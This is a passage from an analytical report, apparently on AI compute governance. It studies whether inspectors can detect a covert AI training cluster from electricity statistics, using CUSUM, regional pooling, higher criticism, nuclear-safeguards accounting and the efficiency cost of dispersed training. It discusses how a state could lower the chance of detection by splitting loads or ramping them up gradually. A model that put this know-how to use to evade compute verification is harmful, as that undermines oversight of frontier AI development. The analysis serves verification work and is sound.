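| 6 | 115 MW | 130 MW |
| 12 | 82 MW | 118 MW |
| 24 | 58 MW | 133 MW |
| 60 | 37 MW | 193 MW |

With drift, the comparison is most accurate with about a year of data on each side, and five years is worse than six months. A 500 MW load is easy to see in this region at every length after the first. But if the region and its errors were ten times as large, the smallest possible error would be about 1,180 MW, and the same load would not stand out in this comparison however long we waited.

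### Adding up the evidence month by month

The inspector doesn't know when the cluster started, so the test has to work for any starting date. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test does this by keeping a running total. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control, to detect quickly when a process has gone out of adjustment.

The analyst first predicts demand from data that predate any suspected cluster. Each month's residual, r, is actual demand minus that prediction. The running total S is then

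S this month = max(0, S last month + r − k),

and the analyst raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. The allowance k is usually half the load that the test is meant to find. Subtracting it makes the total tend downward when there is no cluster, and the zero stops a run of low months from building up a deficit that would hide a later rise.

Suppose a region's monthly residuals are independent, with a standard deviation of 500 MW, and a 500 MW cluster starts in month 1. The analyst sets k at 250 MW and h at 2,000 MW.

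| Month | Ordinary error | Residual with the cluster | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −600 MW | −100 MW | 0 |
| 2 | +600 MW | 1,100 MW | 850 |
| 3 | +100 MW | 600 MW | 1,200 |
| 4 | −800 MW | −300 MW | 650 |
| 5 | +300 MW | 800 MW | 1,200 |
| 6 | +400 MW | 900 MW | 1,850 |
| 7 | −300 MW | 200 MW | 1,800 |
| 8 | +500 MW | 1,000 MW | 2,550 |

The alarm comes in month 8, although no single month exceeds 1,163 MW, the limit for a 1% false-alarm rate. With these settings and normally distributed errors, the test takes a little over eight months on average to find the cluster and raises a false alarm about once in 28 years. Testing each month separately would take about 25 months at the same false-alarm rate.

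The time to detection rises steeply with the noise. The next table uses a false-alarm rate of one every 28 years, with k and h adjusted for each load. The German and American standard deviations come from year-on-year changes, so they are only a rough guide to the errors against a fixed prediction.

| Place | Monthly standard deviation | Average time to detect 500 MW | Average time to detect 2,000 MW |
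|---|---|---|---|
| Very small system, such as Iceland (assumed) | 100 MW | 1 month | 1 month |
| Region in the example | 500 MW | 8 months | 1 month |
| Germany | 1,200 MW | 29 months | 4 months |
| United States, without households | 2,900 MW | about 80 months | 14 months |

These times assume independent errors, so the longer ones are much too optimistic. A recession or an industrial boom could easily set off the alarm within 80 months. Even moderate persistence in the errors delays detection. Suppose that in the example region each month's error has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous month's. To avoid frequent false alarms, the analyst subtracts 0.8 of the previous month's residual from the current month's before adding it to the total. The remainder has a standard deviation of 300 MW, but the cluster contributes only 100 MW to it after the cluster's first month. The average time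 to detection rises from eight months to about three years.

### Sudden and gradual starts

A cluster that reaches full power at once causes a jump in electricity demand, which ordinary growth rarely does. But many data centers fill up in stages, as Google's Omaha site is doing, and the gradual rise in demand looks much like the effect of a growing economy.

In a region with an annual residual of 1 TWh, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 98% chance of detecting a 500 MW cluster that runs at full power from January 1. If the same load arrives in three equal yearly steps, each step adds 1.5 TWh, and the chance of detection in the first year falls to 19%. The chance may be lower still in the second year, because an analyst who updates the trend will treat part of the cluster's growth as normal and expect it to continue.

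CUSUM also takes longer to detect a cluster that grows gradually. In the region with the 500 MW monthly error, a cluster that grows evenly to 500 MW over two years stays at or below the allowance of 250 MW for the first twelve months. Ignoring random errors, the running total doesn't pass its limit until month 26, compared with month 9 if the full 500 MW starts at once.

The inspector can recover some of this by fixing the trend at the date of the agreement and testing the total rise since then. After three years, the staged cluster has added 4.4 TWh, while three independent yearly errors of 1 TWh combine to about 1.7 TWh. This gives a 58% chance of detection at the same 1% false-alarm rate. The method works only if the old trend still describes the region's demand after the inspector subtracts any new declared data centers.

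### Would the alarm come in time?

A 500 MW supply can power 390,000 H100s, which would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 74 days at 40% of their top speed. With the hardware that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, the same run would take 25 days on the same power. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take the H100s about 18 hours.

If the H100 cluster started on January 1 in a region with the American reporting schedule, its first 10²⁷ FLOP run would end in mid-March. The January sales figures would come out about ten days later. If CUSUM needed eight months of data, it would raise the alarm in late October, and by then the cluster could have finished almost four such runs. China's faster monthly release would bring the alarm forward by about a month if provincial figures came out as quickly as national ones.

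A bigger cluster can be detected sooner, but it also finishes its training run sooner. At 2,000 MW, the run would take less than three weeks. The example region's test would usually need only one month of data, so most of the delay would be the eight weeks before publication, whereas noise causes most of the delay for a small load. The inspector would have time to interrupt only a much longer run. A 500 MW cluster of H100s would need about two years for 10²⁸ FLOP, so an alarm after ten months would come before the halfway point.

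Hourly data remove the reporting delay, but they don't provide 720 independent observations a month, because neighboring hours share the same weather and economic conditions. European grid operators must publish load forecasts alongside the actual load, so an inspector can compare the two. A day-ahead forecast soon adjusts to a new load because the forecaster can see yesterday's demand. A year-ahead forecast made before the cluster started can't adjust, but it is less accurate and may already include the cluster if the operator knew about it. These limits matter little in a system as small as Iceland's, where hourly figures would show a sudden 500 MW increase within days.

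A late alarm could still let inspectors stop the cluster from training another model, although it can't undo a finished run, and the state can copy the resulting model to other computers. A late alarm is more useful under an agreement that bans undeclared clusters, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, than under one that limits only training runs. An undeclared cluster violates the ban for as long as it exists, so inspectors don't have to catch it during a particular run.

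## How far does splitting the load across regions lower the chance of detection?

A state can hide a cluster from an analyst who tests each region separately by spreading it over several regions. But the national total rises by the same amount however the state divides the load, so the cluster remains at least as detectable as it is in that total. In Ireland, an analyst would detect a 500 MW cluster from the national total. In the United States, the national total provides almost no evidence of a cluster that size.

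### One load in ten regions

In a hypothetical country with ten regions, each region's residual has a standard deviation of 1 TWh, and the residuals are independent. A 500 MW cluster uses 4.38 TWh a year. If the whole cluster is in one region and the inspector knows which, the detection ratio is 4.38, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate almost always detects it.

If the state divides the load evenly, each region's demand rises by 0.44 TWh. A test of any one region then raises an alarm in 11% of cases, about twice as often as it would with no cluster.

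The inspector can instead add up the ten residuals. The ten shares again total 4.38 TWh, while the errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16 TWh. The detection ratio is 1.39, about a third of its value before the load was split, compared with a tenth when the inspector tests only one region.

| Where the cluster is | What the inspector tests | Detection ratio | Detection probability at 5% false alarms |
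|---|---|---|---|
| One known region | That region | 4.38 | over 99% |
| Split evenly over ten | One region | 0.44 | 11% |
| Split evenly over ten | All ten pooled | 1.39 | 40% |

If the regional figures add up to the national one, the pooled test is a test of the national total. It therefore has a 40% chance of detecting the cluster however the load is split, including when it is all in one region.

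### Why no split can do better

For the general result, let s be the list of hidden loads, one for each region, which add up to L. Let C be the covariance matrix of the residuals. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each region's residuals, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of regions, which measure how much the two regions' residuals move together.

The inspector can combine the regions with any set of weights w, counting some regions more heavily than others. The hidden loads shift the weighted sum of the residuals by w′s, which is each weight times each load, added up. The standard deviation of the weighted sum is √(w′Cw), so

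detection ratio = w′s / √(w′Cw).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large this ratio can be. For any two lists of numbers, it puts the square of the sum of their products at or below the sum of the squares of one list times the sum of the squares of the other. Applied to the lists C^½w and C^−½s, it gives

(w′s)² ≤ (w′Cw) × (s′C⁻¹s).

No choice of weights can therefore give a detection ratio above √(s′C⁻¹s), and the weights w = C⁻¹s reach that value. If the errors follow a bell curve, no other test based on the residuals does better than this weighted sum at the same false-alarm rate.

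Now give every region a weight of 1. The shift w′s becomes the whole hidden load, L, and w′Cw becomes the variance of the national residual. Writing σ for the standard deviation of that residual, the same inequality reads

√(s′C⁻¹s) ≥ L / σ.

The best test is at least as good as testing the national total, because the inspector can always choose to test the national total. This is true for every split, even or uneven, over two regions or thirty. If one of the ten regions holds 3 TWh of the load and another holds 1.38 TWh, the best test has a ratio of √(3² + 1.38²), or 3.30, compared with 1.39 for the national total.

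The best test requires the inspector to know how the load is split across regions, which the state is unlikely to disclose. Testing the national total doesn't require this knowledge, so the inspector can achieve a detection ratio of at least L/σ, provided the published figures include the cluster's electricity use. Dispersing the cluster also multiplies L by the overhead factor of distributed training.

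### When regions move together

In practice, regional errors are correlated, and the comparison of Guangzhou with the whole of China suggested a correlation of about 0.3. If every pair of the ten regions has that correlation, their errors cancel less, and the standard deviation of the national residual rises from 3.16 to 6.08 TWh. The pooled detection ratio then falls to 0.72, and the chance of detection from 40% to 18%.

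The same correlation helps the inspector when the cluster is in a single region. The other nine regions serve as controls, because their demand partly predicts what the suspect region's demand would have been without a cluster. With a correlation of 0.3, the best test subtracts 0.79 times the average residual of the other nine regions from the suspect region's residual. This reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 TWh to 0.87 TWh and raises the detection ratio from 4.38 to 5.02.

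Suppose the suspect region used 2.5 TWh more than the model predicted. If the other nine regions also exceeded their predictions, by 1.5 TWh on average, the adjusted excess is only 1.3 TWh, or 1.5 standard deviations, and the test raises no alarm. If the other nine matched their predictions, the excess stays at 2.5 TWh, or 2.9 standard deviations, and the inspector has reason to investigate.

| Correlation between regions | Ratio, one known region with the others as controls | Ratio, even split | Detection probability, even split |
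|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.38 | 1.39 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 5.02 | 0.72 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 9.30 | 0.48 | 12% |

Control regions are of little use if they contain part of the cluster. With an even split and a correlation of 0.3, subtracting the controls removes most of each region's share of the cluster's load along with the ordinary variation in demand. The test detects the remaining 0.09 TWh in only 6% of cases. An inspector who compares provinces with one another should therefore also test total demand.

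Foreign countries make better controls for the total, since a cluster hidden in one country adds nothing to its neighbor's demand. If the residuals of two countries have a correlation of 0.6, subtracting the part of one that the other predicts leaves 80% of the original error and raises L/σ by a quarter. That would be a real gain for a mid-sized country with a similar neighbor. For a country as large as China or the United States, L/σ is so close to zero that it would still be very small after this increase.

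### The United States and Ireland

In US electricity sales to non-household customers, a 500 MW cluster has a detection ratio of only 0.14. The lower bound on detection still holds, but it is too low to be of much use to an inspector.

State figures make detection much more likely than national figures do if the cluster is all in one state. EIA's *2023 Total Electric Industry- Sales* divides each state's sales by type of customer, so an analyst can leave out households as before. The next table is based on an assumed residual of 2% of non-household sales for a typical state, which is higher than the national 1.2% because some state movements cancel in the total. For 50 equal states, these two percentages would imply a correlation of about 0.35 between state residuals, close to the Chinese estimate, though a state residual of 3% would imply only 0.14. The last column gives the chance of detection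 when the inspector searches all 50 states and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm somewhere in the country.

| Place | Non-household sales | Residual | Detection ratio for 500 MW | Detection probability if the inspector knows the state | Detection probability in a 50-state search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 156.7 TWh | 3.1 TWh | 1.4 | 40% | 5% |
| Washington | 50.6 TWh | 1.0 TWh | 4.3 | over 99% | 89% |
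| Oregon | 37.5 TWh | 0.75 TWh | 5.8 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Nevada | 24.7 TWh | 0.49 TWh | 8.9 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Wyoming | 13.8 TWh | 0.28 TWh | 16 | over 99% | over 99% |

California also illustrates the use of controls. According to EIA's *US Electricity Profile 2024* (2025), the state's total sales were 245.7 TWh in 2024, 6.2 TWh more than in 2023. This increase averages about 710 MW, more than a 500 MW cluster draws. But it amounts to 2.6%, the same as national growth that year, so almost nothing remains to explain once the inspector subtracts the growth California shared with the rest of the country. The inspector would need more years of data to know how much weight to give this comparison, because a single year can't show how closely California usually follows the nation.

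Alaska's electricity sales rose by 0.02 TWh in the same year, equivalent to an average load of 2.5 MW. A 500 MW cluster would have raised sales by almost three-quarters, an increase visible without a regression.

In the United States, then, the regional figures are useful and the national figure adds little. In Ireland, by contrast, the national figure is useful. *Data centres accounted for more than fifth of Ireland's electricity usage* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that metered consumption was 31.9 TWh in 2024, up 4.3% from 2023. That increase of about 1.3 TWh equals an average load of 150 MW and includes all the growth of the country's declared data centers. Adding a 500 MW cluster running all year would have raised the growth in consumption to nearly 19%.

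Ireland publishes a separate figure for its largest electricity customers, the group where a cluster would most naturally belong. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), these customers used 9.1 TWh in 2023 and 10.8 TWh in 2025, with growth of 9.2% in 2025 alone. The 2025 increase averages 104 MW, so a 500 MW cluster would have made that increase almost six times as large.

With the 2% residual assumed earlier for Ireland, the detection ratio in the national total is 6.8, and the bound guarantees a ratio of at least 6.8 however the load is divided among sites. The national test has an even chance of detecting a total hidden load of about 120 MW, whether it is in one building or twenty. In the United States, the corresponding figure is 5,900 MW.

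The inspector has to subtract the growth of declared data centers, which is itself large. Their share of Irish electricity consumption rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, while total consumption grew by 30%. Data centers therefore added about 5.8 TWh to annual consumption over those nine years, which is roughly four-fifths of the whole increase and more than a 500 MW cluster would use in a year.

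County figures would add little to the Irish test and would introduce new errors. The CSO publishes non-household consumption by county, but it had to assign many customers to counties from their addresses, some of which gave only a place name. It warns that it may revise the figures to correct errors in the county coding. If it reassigns a factory from one county to another, one county's demand jumps and the other's falls by the same amount. An analyst watching the counties could mistake the jump for a cluster, while the national total would not change.

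### The price of not knowing where to look

The ratio of 4.38 in the ten-region example applies only if the inspector already suspects the right region. Otherwise the inspector has to test all ten, and ten tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each would produce at least one false alarm in 40% of years. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each region's rate is then 0.5%, and the limit rises from 1.645 to 2.576 standard deviations.

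The probability of detecting a cluster confined to one region falls only from over 99% to 97%, because its ratio of 4.38 is far above either limit. The probability falls more when the load is divided, as the next table shows for equal shares and independent regions. In every column, the false-alarm rate for the whole country is 5%.

| Regions sharing the load | Ten separate tests | National total | Sum of squared residuals |
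|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 40% | 87% |
| 2 | 59% | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 22% | 40% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 40% | 12% |

The last column uses a version of the analysis of variance (ANOVA), which squares each residual, divides it by its usual variance and adds up the results. Many small deviations can make that sum large even if none is striking. But squaring discards the sign, so an unexplained fall in demand counts as evidence just as much as a rise. A covert cluster can only raise demand, and the plain total keeps the sign, so it detects an evenly divided load more than three times as often as the ANOVA version.

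An inspector can test both the regions and the national total. If half of the 5% goes to the national total and the other half to the ten regions, the combined test finds a cluster in one region at least 94% of the time and an evenly divided one at least 28% of the time. In each case it is slightly less likely to find the cluster than the better of the two methods, but it avoids the worst results of both.

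Scan tests fall between them. An analyst who expects the sites to be close together, perhaps because they share data links, can add up the residuals of neighboring regions and look for the group with the largest excess. If the ten regions lie in a row, they form nine neighboring pairs. A load shared by one pair has a combined detection ratio of 3.10. With the false-alarm rate divided among nine tests, the chance that this pair sets off the alarm is 71%, compared with 59% for ten tests of single regions.

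Scanning more groups of regions soon makes detection less likely. The same row contains 55 blocks of one to ten neighboring regions. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among them raises the limit to 3.12 standard deviations, and the pair containing the load then sets off the alarm in only 49% of cases. This limit is stricter than necessary because overlapping blocks tend to raise alarms together, but a more exact limit would not remove the problem. An analyst should therefore choose the groups beforehand, on grounds independent of the data being tested.

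The best test for hidden effects depends on how many of the possible effects are real. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) considers a large number p of possible effects, of which only about p^(1−α) are real. When α is at most ½, so that at least about √p effects are real, ANOVA is essentially the best test under some conditions. When α is at least ¾, so that at most about the fourth root of p are real, it is best to test each effect separately against a stricter threshold. For values of α between ½ and ¾, neither method is the best and both sometimes have no power at all, so the paper recommends a method called higher criticism.

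For the roughly 3,300 American electricity companies, the dividing lines would be at about 8 and 57 affected companies. For 30 provinces, they would be at 2 and 5 affected provinces. These results are for a very large number of companies or provinces, so they are only a rough guide for 30 provinces. Like the sum of squares in the table, the ANOVA test doesn't distinguish increases in demand from decreases.

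Higher criticism looks for an excess of moderately unusual results. The statistician John Tukey gave it the name in 1976, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned it into a test. The analyst first converts each region's residual into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a residual at least that high. If there is no cluster, about 5% of the p-values should lie below 5%, about 1% below 1%, and so on. The analyst sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

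HC = the largest value, over i, of √n × (i/n − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the i-th smallest. The fraction i/n is the share of p-values that are as small as pᵢ or smaller, so the formula measures how far the actual share exceeds the expected one, in standard deviations.

Suppose that 5 of 30 provinces have p-values of 5% or less. Chance alone would produce 1.5 on average, so if the provinces were independent, the excess would be 2.9 standard deviations. Five or more would then occur by chance in only 1.6% of years, although perhaps none of the five would pass the strict limit for 30 separate tests. Higher criticism calculates this excess at every cutoff instead of only 5%, so it needs a higher limit than a test with one cutoff chosen in advance.

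Donoho and Jin proved that, for many independent tests, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best test would, without requiring the analyst to know the number and size of the effects, as the best test does. Their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), covers extensions such as hidden effects of varying size, which unequal sites would usually produce.

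Electricity data violate the test's assumption of independence. Five provinces may pass the limit together because solar factories are booming in all five, and the formula would count that as five separate pieces of evidence. The inspector would first have to remove the movements that the provinces share. The inspector may also have several series for each province, such as industrial sales and peak load. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to such data without losing its guarantee. The practical solution is to reduce each province's series to a single number before running the test.

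Higher criticism also depends on accurate p-values, which depend on the shape of the noise. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) develops alternative tests for noise whose distribution is unknown but symmetric. Electricity demand may not be symmetric, since a recession can cut it faster than ordinary growth raises it.

### The precedent in nuclear accounting

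Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. Plant operators keep accounts for each plant or part of a plant, known as a material balance area, and IAEA inspectors examine the records and verify the inventory. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as

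MUF = starting inventory + additions − removals − final inventory.

If an area starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg, ships 45 kg and ends with 104.2 kg, its MUF is 0.8 kg. MUF should be zero in a plant that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Some MUF is normal in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because these can't be measured perfectly. The glossary lists the expected error for each kind of plant, from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing.

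In nuclear accounting, as with electricity, a small percentage error in a large total can exceed the amount that matters. A plant that reprocesses 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1% error has a standard deviation of 80 kg. The IAEA regards about 8 kg as enough for a bomb, which gives a detection ratio of 0.1, slightly lower than for a 500 MW cluster in the American total. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts that Marvin Miller of MIT argued in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, for technical and political reasons.

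Drawing up accounts more often or for smaller areas may not make detection more likely. In *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, Avenhaus and Frick (1974) modelled a contest in which the operator chooses how much material to take in each period and the inspector chooses the alarm limits. They proved that one balance over the whole year gives a higher guaranteed detection probability than several balances tested separately.

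In Avenhaus and Frick's plant data, the error of the annual balance is about 8 kg, so a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a loss of 32 kg 99% of the time. If the inspector instead tested twelve monthly balances with equal limits, and the same loss were spread evenly over the year, the chance of detecting it would drop to about 59%. Shorter periods allow an earlier alarm, however, so they suggest setting the lowest acceptable detection probability first and then dividing the year into as many periods as that permits.

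Their proof left open whether a cleverer way of combining the balances could beat the single annual test. Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981), settled the matter. The theorem, which Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, restates and proves, concerns a series of balances with normally distributed errors and a known covariance matrix. The operator may divide a fixed total loss among them in any way. At a given false-alarm rate, the test with the highest guaranteed detection probability is the one that adds up all the balances and ignores the intermediate inventories. Its detection probability is

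Φ(total loss / standard deviation of the summed balance − limit),

which is the formula for the national total with kilograms in place of terawatt-hours.

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound shows that testing the total guarantees a certain detection probability however the loss is divided. The theorem also shows that no other test guarantees a higher one. To prove this, Avenhaus finds a division of the loss against which even the best test designed for that division does no better than testing the total. An inspector who knows or correctly guesses how the operator divided the loss can still do better, as can one who finds the whole cluster in a single province.

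Avenhaus writes about successive periods, but his proof requires only a set of balances and their covariance matrix, so it also applies to neighboring areas or provinces. The title of the 1981 paper mentions both time and space.

### Known errors and estimated ones

Adding balances together helps detection more in a nuclear plant than in a power grid, because errors in measuring the plant's inventories cancel. Each inventory closes one balance and opens the next, so an error in measuring it raises one balance, lowers the other and disappears from the sum. *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data* (Burr and Hamada, 2014) gives the values that Avenhaus and Jaech used for monthly balances, with an error of 1 unit for each inventory and 0.5 for each month's transfers. A single month's balance has an error of 1.5 units. If the twelve monthly balances were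 independent, their sum would have an error of 5.2 units, but the cancellation reduces the error in the annual balance to 2.2.

Some errors in regional electricity statistics cancel when the regions are added together. A faulty meter on a line between two provinces overstates one province's use and understates the other's, and recording an Irish factory in the wrong county does the same to the two counties. But the effects of a recession or a heat wave don't cancel, because many regions share them.

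A more serious difference is that nuclear material obeys a conservation law. If nobody has taken any and the instruments are accurate, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. No physical law determines how much electricity a province should use, so anything missing from the inspector's model, such as a new industry, looks like a hidden load. A nuclear inspector can also ask for the material to be reweighed, but nobody can repeat last year's demand under controlled conditions.

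Measurement errors pose a similar problem. Avenhaus assumes that inspectors know them from long experience, and laboratories can measure them by weighing a standard mass many times or analyzing the same sample repeatedly. But Burr and Hamada point out that the covariance matrix always contains some estimation error, that earlier evaluations of these tests ignored it, and that it can noticeably change both false alarms and detection. They propose improving the estimate with a plant's early balances, from before the formal tests begin.

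In one of their simulations, the initial estimates of the errors are 25% too low. If uncorrected, this underestimate would raise a test's false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to 11%. The increase would be proportionally larger for a stricter test. An intended rate of 0.1%, which an inspector would need for each state in a 50-state search, would become 1%.

For electricity, the inspector may have only eight or ten comparable years of data to estimate the size of a normal residual. With eight years, allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raises the limit from 1.6 to about 2.0 standard deviations for a single 5% test, and from 3.1 to about 5.1 for a 0.1% test. In the 50-state search, the cluster in Washington had a detection ratio of 4.3 and an 89% chance of detection. With the limit raised to 5.1, it would escape detection more often than not.

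The covariance matrix is even harder to estimate. It contains 55 separate numbers for ten regions and 465 for 30 provinces. Eight annual residuals per region are too few to calculate its inverse, C⁻¹, because some combination of the regions will appear not to have varied at all. The formula for the best test would put all its weight on that combination, and the next ordinary fluctuation would look like overwhelming evidence of a cluster.

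Monthly data help to some extent. An analyst can also simplify the matrix by assuming that every pair of regions has the same correlation, or that the correlations come from a few shared causes such as temperature and industrial output. The test's reliability then depends on that assumption. Testing the national total requires estimating only one standard deviation, so it remains usable when the data are too poor for a more elaborate test.

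## What does dispersal cost in training efficiency?

A few large sites with fast dedicated links can train a model in perhaps 5% more time than a single site. Hundreds or thousands of tiny sites on ordinary internet connections might need six or more times as much computation for the same result. That extra computation helps an inspector only if it adds to the cluster's load. If the state has no spare chips to do it, training takes longer at the same load.

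### What the sites have to exchange

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes in small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. The simplest way to split this work among sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, processes part of the batch and sends its gradient to the others. The sites average the gradients before the next step, so all the copies stay identical.

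A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so it is as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

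With about 235,000 steps, the whole run would last some 5,000 years.

Distance delays communication between sites, but this matters much less than bandwidth. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fiber, and adding bandwidth does not shorten that time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that uses 10 GW at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Each step takes about 4.8 seconds to compute, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange between sites, so a 100-day run would last at most 105 days. The signal's travel time is only 24 milliseconds of that quarter second. Sending the gradient takes most of the rest, because the model has 72 trillion parameters. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but fiber and switches would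 still add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

Companies already distribute training over shorter distances or on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has trained on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings since Llama 4.

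The loss depends heavily on how engineers divide the work. In Meta's tests, Li and colleagues restricted the links between two groups of chips to a sixteenth of full capacity. Under that limit, a conventional 17-billion-parameter model trained 28% faster when the groups divided the data than when they divided the model's layers. But a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, trained 49% faster when the groups divided the layers. A bad choice can therefore reduce efficiency by far more than Epoch AI's 5%, though a competent team would test the alternatives first.

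Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for it. Using several sites requires more permits and more complicated software, and adds more links that can fail. The extra work falls on engineers and managers, so it hardly shows up in electricity use.

### Exchanging less often

Without dedicated fiber, the main remedy is to exchange data less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which builds on an older method called local SGD. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others. It then works out how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange, and the sites average these movements:

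Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (θ_old − θ_m).

Here M is the number of sites, θ_old is the shared set of parameters after the last exchange, and θ_m is site m's current set. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ_old. It also carries over part of its earlier updates, which improves the result. Every site then continues training from the new shared model.

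If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps (H = 100) instead of every step, they send about a hundredth as much data. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time while training a 405-billion-parameter model. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second. Exchanging every 100 steps reduced this to 34 gigabits per second, and every 300 steps to 13.

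The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares training to walking downhill. Two copies may descend parallel valleys, and the average of their positions may lie on the hill between them.

Later versions of DiLoCo mostly reduce the time chips spend waiting. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, and rounds the exchanged numbers to 4 bits. According to Epoch AI, these changes together reduce the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism. Factored Gossip DiLoCo (2026) lets the copies of the model agree only approximately after each round. In its experiments, the chips spent much more of their time computing, and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo or slightly worse.

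In the Decoupled DiLoCo training method, sites don't wait for others that are slow or have failed. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for data parallelism.

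The same method loses less time to hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that often failed. Eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional cluster that could keep running without its failed chips. But a single large site could divide its own chips into eight groups and get the same benefit, so this gain doesn't offset the efficiency lost by spreading chips across distant sites.

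### How much learning is lost

Charles and colleagues measured the effect of drift by training the same models with one, two, four and eight copies, synchronizing every 30 steps. They compared the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At 2.4 billion parameters, the final loss was 2.317 with one copy and 2.351 with eight.

A difference of 1.5% sounds negligible, but loss falls very slowly as computation increases. Their fitted law for a single copy makes loss proportional to N^−0.0961, where N is the number of parameters. They increased the amount of training text in proportion to N, so computation grew as N² and loss was proportional to computation^−0.048. To reach the single copy's loss, the eight copies would therefore need

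(2.351 / 2.317)^(1 / 0.048) ≈ 1.35

times as much computation. The same conversion gives the other entries in the table, if each copy stands for one site.

| Model size (parameters) | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.26 |
| 550 million | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 2.4 billion | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| 10 billion | 1.00 | 1.10 | – |

The single copy in this comparison also used the outer optimizer, which helped even when there was nothing to synchronize. Compared with ordinary data parallelism, eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model would need only 1.25 times as much computation. The higher figure is fairer here, because a state with a single site could use the outer optimizer too.

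The penalty shrinks as models grow. Frontier models are far larger than 10 billion parameters, so if the trend continues, their penalty for using four or eight sites would be only a few percent. That is an extrapolation, and the 10-billion-parameter results are less certain than the rest because the researchers predicted the training settings for that size instead of searching for the best ones.

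Google's newer results are similar. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that models with up to 9 billion parameters scored as well on benchmarks after training in eight separate groups as after conventional training. Benchmarks are less sensitive than loss, though, so a model that needed 10% more computation could easily score the same. A 2-billion-parameter model's average score on image tasks fell from 36.8 with two groups to 33.6 with 16, while its text scores barely changed.

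### The largest runs over the internet

The best evidence from outside the large companies is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, contributed to each round. They computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024.

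Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text at a single location. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of dispersal on training efficiency, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and training data and methods have improved since.

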